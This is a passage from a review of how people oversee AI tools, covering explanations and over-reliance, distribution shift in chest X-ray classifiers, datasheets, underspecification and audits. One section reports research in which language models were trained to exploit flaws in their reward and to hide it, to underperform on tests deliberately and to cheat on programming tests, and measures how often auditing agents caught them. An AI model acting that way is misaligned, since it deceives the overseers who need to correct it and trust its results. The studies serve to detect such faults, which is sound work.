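In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced over-reliance when the mazes were large (50 squares to a side), where tracing a path is much quicker than finding one. It had no measurable effect when they were small or medium. In the second study, written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the drawn path. These are harder to follow, and people accepted more wrong answers with them than with the drawn path. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In a further study with 114 people,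 over-reliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

The hypothesis can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, *V* the value of getting the answer right, and *c* the cost of checking. If false alarms are ignored, checking pays when

*p* × *q* × *V* > *c*.

If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes and checking always leads to the right exit, each check is worth 10 cents on average at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

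The formula also fits Dell'Acqua's study, in which recruiters made less effort with a more accurate AI. A more accurate AI has a lower *p*, which makes each check worth less. Buijsman adds that more experienced recruiters did better than others with the 75% accurate AI but worse with the 85% accurate one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves. The study varied the AI's accuracy, not its explanations, so it supports only the part of the hypothesis about effort.

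The formula shows how knowing the failure conditions and having outputs explained can both help the ward doctor. The tool is wrong on 5% of standing films and 35% of bedside films. If everything else is equal, checking a bedside film is worth seven times as much, so the warning about bedside films helps her decide where to spend her time. An explanation is then useful if it makes the check quicker or more likely to succeed. A heat map over a lung may do neither, because she still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is pneumonia. If the tool reported a fracture and drew a line along it, she might be able to confirm or reject the finding at a glance.

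Davidovic's claim therefore needs a qualification, because an explanation that lets users check an output easily can improve safety beyond what a list of failures offers. The maze experiments show this under very favourable conditions. The explanations were simulated so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Medical diagnoses and hiring decisions can rarely be proved right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews many other experiments and finds that feature-importance explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance, and many studies found that they made reliance worse.

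### Whether the failed methods explained anything

Buijsman instead concludes that the disappointing results show little about how real understanding would affect reliance, because the explanation methods tested failed to make the systems less opaque. In several studies, people who saw feature scores or counterfactuals relied on the AI no more appropriately than people who didn't. Studies of this kind also found that such explanations didn't help people predict what the system would do with new inputs, although on most philosophical accounts, grasping an explanation should make a thing easier to predict.

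This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the failures as proof that understanding is useless. His defence would be poor if he simply refused to call anything that failed an explanation, but he has an independent test, which is whether people can predict the system's outputs. Researchers could check whether people who pass this test also rely on the system more appropriately. Bansal and colleagues warn against assuming that they will, because how well people guess a model's outputs is a poor guide to how well they decide with its help.

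The maze results also show that people can check an AI's answer without understanding how the system works. A drawn path doesn't show them how the AI searches a maze or help them predict which exit it will choose next time, but they can see whether the path goes through a wall. For a user who cares about safety, being able to check the answer may matter more than understanding the system. Buijsman partly agrees, since he expects good explanations to help by making outputs easier to check. He cites the maze experiments and a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues as evidence that explanations designed for this purpose reduce over-reliance and improve performance.

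He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024), in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who got bare answers relied on it more. When the chatbot later became less accurate, they relied on it just as much as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst. Explanations reduced reliance in this experiment, whereas they increased it in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that reading an explanation for each puzzle kept people thinking about the problem, but this account doesn't show whether it did.

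### Language models that explain their answers

A language model can explain its answers in prose without a separate method such as LIME. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) draws on a distinction between explanations that describe how a model reached its output and explanations tailored to win a reader's trust. A language model learns to explain largely from text that people wrote, and nothing guarantees that its explanation describes how it reached its answer. The paper cites research in which misleading cues in a prompt changed the models' answers but never appeared in the explanations.

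Kunz and Kuhlmann also had three people rate GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses, and two raters never agreed that an explanation was misleading. This is reassuring for this sample, which was heavily weighted towards requests for facts and lists. The ratings can't show what readers do when the model argues well for a wrong answer.

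*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the model cited sources or when an incorrect explanation contradicted itself. The hypothesis that people over-rely less when answers are easier to check can explain these results. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, and a source gives them somewhere to check the claim, but an explanation that merely sounds plausible doesn't help them check it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter under-reliance without encouraging over-reliance.

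Another result fits this pattern, but it is only a correlation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who based their decisions on the model's explanations reported relying on the model more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. Looking at the evidence may have made people more cautious, or people who were already cautious may have been more likely to look at it.

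*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures how people responded to right and wrong advice separately. People followed most of the wrong advice, overriding it 40.0% of the time without natural-language explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall share of appropriate decisions still rose with explanations, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the AI presented its advice. That gain came from people following correct advice more often, so it gives no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

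Reducing over-reliance does not always make reliance more appropriate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment in which 400 people answered LSAT questions or estimated quantities in images with a language model's help. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

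Professionals can be misled too. Buijsman recounts a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem where the model lacked relevant context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who didn't. A short training session on using GPT-4 widened the gap, which was 29% for users who took the session and 16% for users who did not. Buijsman thinks the trained consultants probably copied the model's output with less independent thought.

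For users of language models, a source is probably more useful than a rationale, provided they open it and the passage shows whether the answer is correct. With a link to the sentence that supports a claim, checking can take very little effort. Checking a reference to a 300-page report with no page number may take longer than finding the answer elsewhere, and a reader who doesn't open the report may trust the model simply because it cited one.

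## What overseers need: using training data to anticipate failure in a new environment

The ward doctor uses the X-ray tool at a hospital where somebody has already measured how often it fails. The manager has to decide whether to use it at a second hospital, where it has never been used. Because the doctor's list of failures describes only the first hospital, Davidovic suggests that people in the manager's position might need to know about the training data. The manager could then compare that data with conditions at the second hospital. In Davidovic's example of a climate model applied to a region its data did not cover, that comparison alone is enough to warn that the model may fail.

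### How a new environment can differ

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. Let *x* be the input, such as a film, and *y* the outcome, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. There are three main kinds of shift:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. The second hospital takes more films at the bedside, but a film with a given appearance is as likely to show pneumonia as before. P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
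- *Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is. Pneumonia is rarer at the second hospital, but films of pneumonia look the same as before. P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same.
- *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The second hospital counts a case as pneumonia only if a laboratory confirms it, so the same film can have a different correct answer. P(*y* | *x*) changes, even if the patients are the same.

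Real hospitals can differ in all three ways at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared 158,323 chest films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana films showed outpatients. The share of films labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap may come from the software that labelled the Mount Sinai films, which counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

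An alarm is much more likely to be correct where the disease is common. Zech and colleagues trained a network on NIH films and set its threshold at each hospital so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases there. Its alarms were correct 1.5% of the time at NIH and 40.1% of the time at Mount Sinai, even though it was slightly worse at clearing films without pneumonia at Mount Sinai. Someone who had learned to ignore the alarms at NIH would make a serious mistake by ignoring them at Mount Sinai.

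### Calculating accuracy before the tool runs

Suppose 40% of the films at the second hospital are standing films and 60% are bedside films. If the tool reads each kind as well as it did at the first hospital, its expected accuracy is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.38 + 0.39 = 0.77, or 77%.

The tool beat the doctors by nine percentage points at the first hospital, but would fall three points short of their 80% at the second. The manager can calculate this before anyone uses the tool there. She can also work out that always following the tool beats the doctors only where more than half the films are standing films. The second hospital could still use the tool for standing films and leave the rest to doctors, for an expected accuracy of 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 86%.

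The general formula is

expected accuracy = Σ *q*ₖ × *a*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ is the accuracy measured on cases of kind *k* in the old environment, and *q*ₖ is the share of that kind in the new one. This is called *reweighting*, because counting each old test case *q*ₖ/*p*ₖ times gives the same result, where *p*ₖ is the old share. Each standing film counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each bedside film 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. Out of 1,000 films at the first hospital, the tool read 760 standing films and 130 bedside films correctly. After reweighting these become 380 and 390, which again makes 770 out of 1,000.

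The formula assumes that the relation between input and outcome has not changed. It also treats all films of one kind as alike, so the kinds must be narrow enough for that to be roughly true. Label shift can break this assumption. Suppose the tool looks only for pneumonia, and half the bedside films at the first hospital show it. The tool is right on 80% of those and 50% of the others, which gives the 65% used earlier. If only 20% of the bedside films at the second hospital show pneumonia, the tool's accuracy on bedside films there is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 56%, and its overall accuracy is about 72%, not 77%. The manager can correct for this if she knows how common pneumonia is at both hospitals and the tool's accuracy on sick and healthy patients separately.

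The other assumption is that every kind of case in the new environment also occurs in the old data. Suppose a third hospital has the same mix of adult films as the first, but a tenth of its films show children, and the first hospital never treated any. The old share of children's films, *p*ₖ, is zero, so the weight *q*ₖ/*p*ₖ is undefined, and nobody has measured the tool's accuracy on them. The manager can therefore only calculate a range for the overall accuracy. The adult films contribute 0.9 × 0.89 = 80.1 percentage points and the children's films between 0 and 10, so the overall accuracy is between 80.1% and 90.1%. Even the bottom of this range is above the doctors' 80%, but a tool with that accuracy would misread every child's film, so she shouldn't use the overall figure to justify using the tool on children.

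Developers can fill such a gap by collecting the missing cases. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, trained a model on 224,316 chest X-rays of adults, then on 4,172 of children, and tested it on two other collections of children's X-rays.

The 77% depends on the tool's 65% accuracy on bedside films, which came from testing the tool on each kind of film separately. If the manager knew only that 95% of the training films were standing films, she would have reason to suspect that the tool was weaker at the bedside, but she wouldn't know by how much. At 65%, the tool does worse than the doctors at the second hospital, but at 85% it would be right on 0.38 + 0.51 = 89% of the films and do much better than they do. So for covariate shift, Davidovic's overseer needs a list of past failures after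 all, with an error rate for each, and an estimate of the new mix. Knowing the training data helps her more when there is no such error rate, as with the children.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Training data is also useful when tests are misleading. A *shortcut* is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the snow in the wolf photographs. Developers commonly split one collection of data into training and test sets. A shortcut in that collection works in both sets, so the system passes the test and nobody records a failure.

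Zech and colleagues measured this effect using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1.

| Source of the training films | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
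| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' films scored far higher on the pooled films, at 0.931, largely because it could tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers tested it on each hospital's films separately, it scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking the pooled films by hospital alone, without looking at them, would score 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pooled network may still have been somewhat better than the others in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to be sure.

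To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on their films and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence for Davidovic's match. The score at the training hospitals rose as the network got worse elsewhere, so an overseer who saw only that score would have chosen the wrong network. One line giving the pneumonia rate at each source of training data would have warned her.

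COVID-19 produced a more extreme case. Many developers of early systems for detecting the disease on chest X-rays took their positive and negative examples from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sets, such as the style of lettering or the height of the shoulders in the image, therefore distinguished the positive X-rays from the negative ones.

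DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from X-ray films taken in Spain and tested the networks trained on each dataset on the other. For networks trained on one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 on films from the training source to 0.76 on films from the other dataset. For networks trained on the other, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. When the researchers moved the small marker that shows left or right from a positive film to a negative one, the network's estimated probability that the second patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two.

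Concept shift could have explained the falls, because doctors probably choose films with visible signs of disease for journals, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers checked this by counting a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals deployed at least one of the faulty systems, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research.

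An overseer who knew that the first dataset took its positive films from journals and websites and its negative films from NIH could have predicted this failure without any technical knowledge. The Spanish dataset would have been harder to judge. Its positive and negative films came from the same region, and the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in it. But the negative films came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that people who publish datasets routinely report such facts about patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict likely shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek add that each institution in a study should supply both positive and negative films. *A Pipeline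 for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that simply adding more films may not help.

Sometimes an overseer has to know how clinicians work as well as what the data contains. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many NIH X-rays of collapsed lungs already show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it might then miss the cases it is needed to find. A manager could anticipate this failure by asking whether the patients in the training X-rays had already been treated.

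Developers can use the same knowledge to repair a system. Bedside chest X-rays are usually taken from front to back and standing ones from back to front, and a network can use this difference as a shortcut for judging how ill the patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that was trained to ignore the direction of the view and did better than a standard classifier on X-rays from other hospitals.

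### Datasheets and model cards

Two kinds of document record much of what the manager needs. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for datasets, which state why people created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which describe a trained model, including its intended uses, the data behind it, and its measured performance, preferably broken down by group and by conditions of use.

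For the X-ray tool, a good datasheet would give the share of bedside films, the pneumonia rate at each source and the rule for labelling a film positive, and would say that the data included no children. The accuracy figures of 95% and 65% belong on the model card. Davidovic mentions only training data, but a manager needs both documents. She could not have calculated the 77% from the datasheet alone, and with only the model card she could have missed a shortcut that inflated both accuracy figures.

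A datasheet can only contain what its writers noticed. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital stored their images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the films by hand, after a network had learned to tell emergency films from ward films with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates differed between the emergency department and the wards, so a network could have used these image differences as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

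People with access to the data can search it for shortcuts directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant feature, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate the positive films in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections compiled by medical professionals. A manager who has only the datasheet can't run this check, but she can ask the developer whether anyone has.

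The reader of a datasheet must also think of the right question. Buijsman recalls that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the motorway. An overseer would be unlikely to predict that from a description of the training footage. He thinks people generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing. Models trained on the same data can also behave differently in a new environment, a problem known as *underspecification*, so even a perfect datasheet would not replace an audit of the model itself.

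### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

Suppose the manager also wants a language model to summarise patients' letters, some of them in Welsh. She would like to know how much Welsh the training data contained and whether it included medical letters. A general-purpose model learns from an enormous amount of text, so she depends on the developer to describe the data.

Most large developers disclose very little about what went into their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their leading models, with one point per item. Of these items, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, and 20 of those concern data, including its sources, size, languages and subject areas. The companies averaged 9.2 out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most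 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0. The only one of the 34 items that a large majority disclosed was the supplier of their computing power, which doesn't help an overseer predict how a model will handle Welsh letters.

Commercial developers can do better, since IBM scored all 34 points. A developer that releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but averaged only 30 out of 100 on the whole index.

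Even a high score may not show the manager whether a small group of cases is missing from the training data, because several of the items require companies to disclose only the five largest sources of a given type of data. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the training data included the test questions, the model's test score may overstate how well it handles new ones, and reweighting would carry that error into the manager's forecast.

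The average overall score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop is only rough evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter. But only 7 companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 index, down from 14 the year before, and some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. The 2025 scores cover models current in May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. Wan and colleagues did not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and suggested that legislators consider whether to require it.

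Until developers disclose more, the manager can rarely make Davidovic's comparison for a general-purpose model. She can still have Welsh-speaking staff check the model's summaries of a few hundred of the hospital's own letters. That would give her an accuracy figure for Welsh letters, but she would not know why the model gets some of them wrong.

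## What training data cannot reveal, and what tests and model internals add

If the manager knew everything about the X-ray tool's training data, including where each film came from and who labelled it, she could foresee some failures caused by shortcuts. But she still might not foresee how the tool would behave at the next hospital, because the same data can produce tools that behave differently there.

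### Same data, different models

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices, so developers who change only the seed get a different model from the same data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that score about equally well on ordinary tests, which use examples held back from training. If those models behave differently in a new environment, nobody can use their ordinary test scores to decide which one to choose.

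Epidemic forecasting gives the simplest example. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the early case counts determine only that rate. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 and when β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second, so a forecaster can't predict the peak from early case counts alone.

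D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies two standard deviations below and above that average would score about 15% and 25%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to how well it would do on pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

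The training data therefore don't determine which rule a model learns, though they do determine a good deal about how it performs. Every copy did badly on pixelated photographs, and their average score fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from each other. Someone who knew that the training photographs were sharp could have expected poor results, but could not have picked out the better copies.

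Even a shortcut that an overseer can see in the training data may affect some models much more than others. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each version's tendency to associate a job with women matched the share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions did about equally well at the task. An overseer who knew the training text contained this stereotype could not have predicted how strongly a given version would rely on it.

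Medical models have the same problem. The researchers trained ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two gave similarly calibrated probabilities for the four familiar camera types but not for the new one. An overseer with a good datasheet would know that the new camera was missing from the training data and that the system's behaviour on it was therefore uncertain, but she would still have to test the version she was buying.

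More recent systems can also behave differently after training on the same data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using different random seeds. On new recordings from the same collection, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had less effect on how unequally the system treated different groups of speakers, but it still had some.

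The objection may be weaker for larger language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the models' predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. This is less reassuring for an overseer who wants to use a model on unusual material, such as medical letters in Welsh.

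### What stress tests catch and miss

If the data don't determine how a model will behave, someone has to observe it. A *stress test* is a test on cases chosen to probe a particular weakness, not drawn at random from the training collection. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, which the manager could use on the X-ray tool:

- A *stratified* test measures accuracy separately for each group of cases, such as standing and bedside films.
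- A *shifted* test uses cases from different conditions, such as films from the second hospital.
- A *contrastive* test changes one detail of a case that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output changes, as when DeGrave and colleagues moved a marker from one film to another.

A stress test can reveal a failure even if nobody knows its cause, and the manager doesn't need access to the training data or the tool's internals. But someone has to think of the test, and passing one test may be little reason to expect the tool to pass another. When D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 versions of BERT a set of stress tests on sentence meaning, the versions' scores on different tests were mostly weakly related.

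Rare failures are easy to miss even with a large sample. If the tool fails on a kind of film that makes up one in 1,000 films, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 will include no films of that kind.

The result also applies only to the model tested. If the developer retrains the X-ray tool, the manager can't assume that the new version will pass the old tests, even if the data and the design are the same. Published error bars usually leave out this variation between versions. For Black speakers, the group the speech recogniser served worst, the six versions' error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide.

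### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected fault

Output explanations could alert the manager to a shortcut that the testers didn't think of, for example if a heat map keeps highlighting a hospital's name in the corner of the film. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by building faulty models. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a false clue to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to images from other classes made it switch its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

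The researchers tried heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. *Concept scores* measured how much the output depended on a concept the examiner named, and another method ranked the training images that most influenced an output. When an examiner already suspected the tag and chose a tagged image, the heat maps highlighted the tag. But they often highlighted it for sound models too, which would cause false alarms. Both heat maps and concept scores did poorly with the blurred background, even when the examiner knew about it.

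Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people read a warning about possible false clues and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, warning |
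|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The researchers call the methods ineffective for this purpose. The medians suggest a slightly milder conclusion, since people who saw heat maps or concept scores were more hesitant about the faulty model than about the sound one, but a hesitant manager may still buy the tool. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model, so these explanations seem better for checking a suspicion than for raising one.

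*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and argues that some explanation methods may reveal false clues nobody knew about. It proposes testing a method by comparing its explanations for models that rely on a false clue with those for models that don't. This helps researchers choose between methods, but a manager with one tool can't make the comparison without a copy that doesn't rely on the false clue.

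### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Auditors can also question a model at length, or look inside it, without knowing what is wrong. Researchers test how well this works by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

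Human auditing teams are scarce, and a team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, audit 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had made it less likely to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

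With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which needed no access to the audited model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. The tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text.

Tools that examined or altered the models' internals had mixed results. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made the agent slightly worse with models that had the stronger training against confessing. A tool meant to make models more honest cut success to 22.3% overall. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed false leads.

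Another failure resembles the one in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test answers. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into nameable features found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never guessed the behaviour. Someone who knew more about how programmers cheat might have guessed it.

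These figures may not apply to the systems an overseer has to judge. A more capable auditor might use the tools better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary development. The agent's success also varied with how the models were trained, from 51.3% of runs on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools.

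An overseer therefore needs to know how often an audit would find a fault that is there. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%.

If it catches only 22%, the chance is still 8%.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

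*Training-data attribution* is the attempt to identify which training examples caused a model's behaviour. It could help an overseer who has a huge dataset and doesn't know which part matters. The best way to check an attribution is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this with OLMo 2, an open language model. In its last stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. For each pair, the researchers recorded the network's average internal activity as it processed each response, then subtracted the worse response's figures from the better one's. The resulting list of numbers represents the direction in which the pair pushes the model. In a similar way, they calculated a direction for each change in the model's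 behaviour, then looked for pairs that pushed the model in that direction.

Grouping the matches revealed several changes the researchers had not specified in advance. Most were harmless, such as longer replies to greetings. But the model had also begun to comply with some harmful requests when they included an innocent formatting instruction. Standard safety tests had missed this because they present harmful requests without such instructions. The researchers traced the behaviour to pairs of responses in which the one that complied with a harmful request was marked as better than the one that refused.

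Removing the 30,000 pairs that matched the behaviour most closely and retraining the model cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%. These reductions are strong evidence that many of the pairs helped cause the behaviour, although some of the behaviour remained. Someone who had read all the pairs might have noticed the bad labels, but would have struggled to predict that an instruction about format would trigger the fault.

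The method found a fault that nobody was looking for, which the explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly failed to do. But it was applied to an existing model, and a person had to interpret the groups. It also needed the training data and a copy of the model from before the last stage of training. Few developers release both, so the manager would usually have to rely on the developer to run the check.

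Attribution can also produce convincing results that are wrong. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from scores, and then tested whether attribution methods could find the attempts that had taught it. One control ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps by how strongly they pushed the model to change. It did more than four times as well as chance, and in two of three training runs it matched or beat the best method designed for the task. The attempts that the methods identified also changed from run to run. Someone who looked at a single run without this control could easily have believed that an attribution method worked.

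Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An overseer who receives an attribution analysis from a developer should ask which other methods the developer tried, and whether anyone retrained the model to check the result.

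### Predicting behaviour from model internals

If a model's internals reveal which rule it has learned, an overseer might not have to wait for the model to fail. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests this on strings of brackets. A model could classify all the training strings correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested. The training data could not show which rule a model would apply to such strings.

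The models' internals did give an indication, because models with certain internal components usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. In one version of the experiment, however, disabling those components left the models' behaviour on new strings unchanged. The components were therefore a sign of the rule but not necessarily what carried it out. The researchers also knew both candidate rules in advance, whereas an overseer of an X-ray tool rarely has such a short list.

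Knowing what a component does in the model can make the predictions more reliable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs, in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Predictions based on internal features that helped cause the answers did better on these inputs than those based on features chosen without regard to cause. Such predictions could be useful where nobody has yet labelled cases from the new environment.

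Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is not yet a general way to foresee failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for the field. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) adds that researchers can get an illusion of understanding if they check an interpretation only on the kind of data that produced it. It proposes testing interpretations on data changed so that a suspected shortcut no longer works.

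### What the manager needs to know

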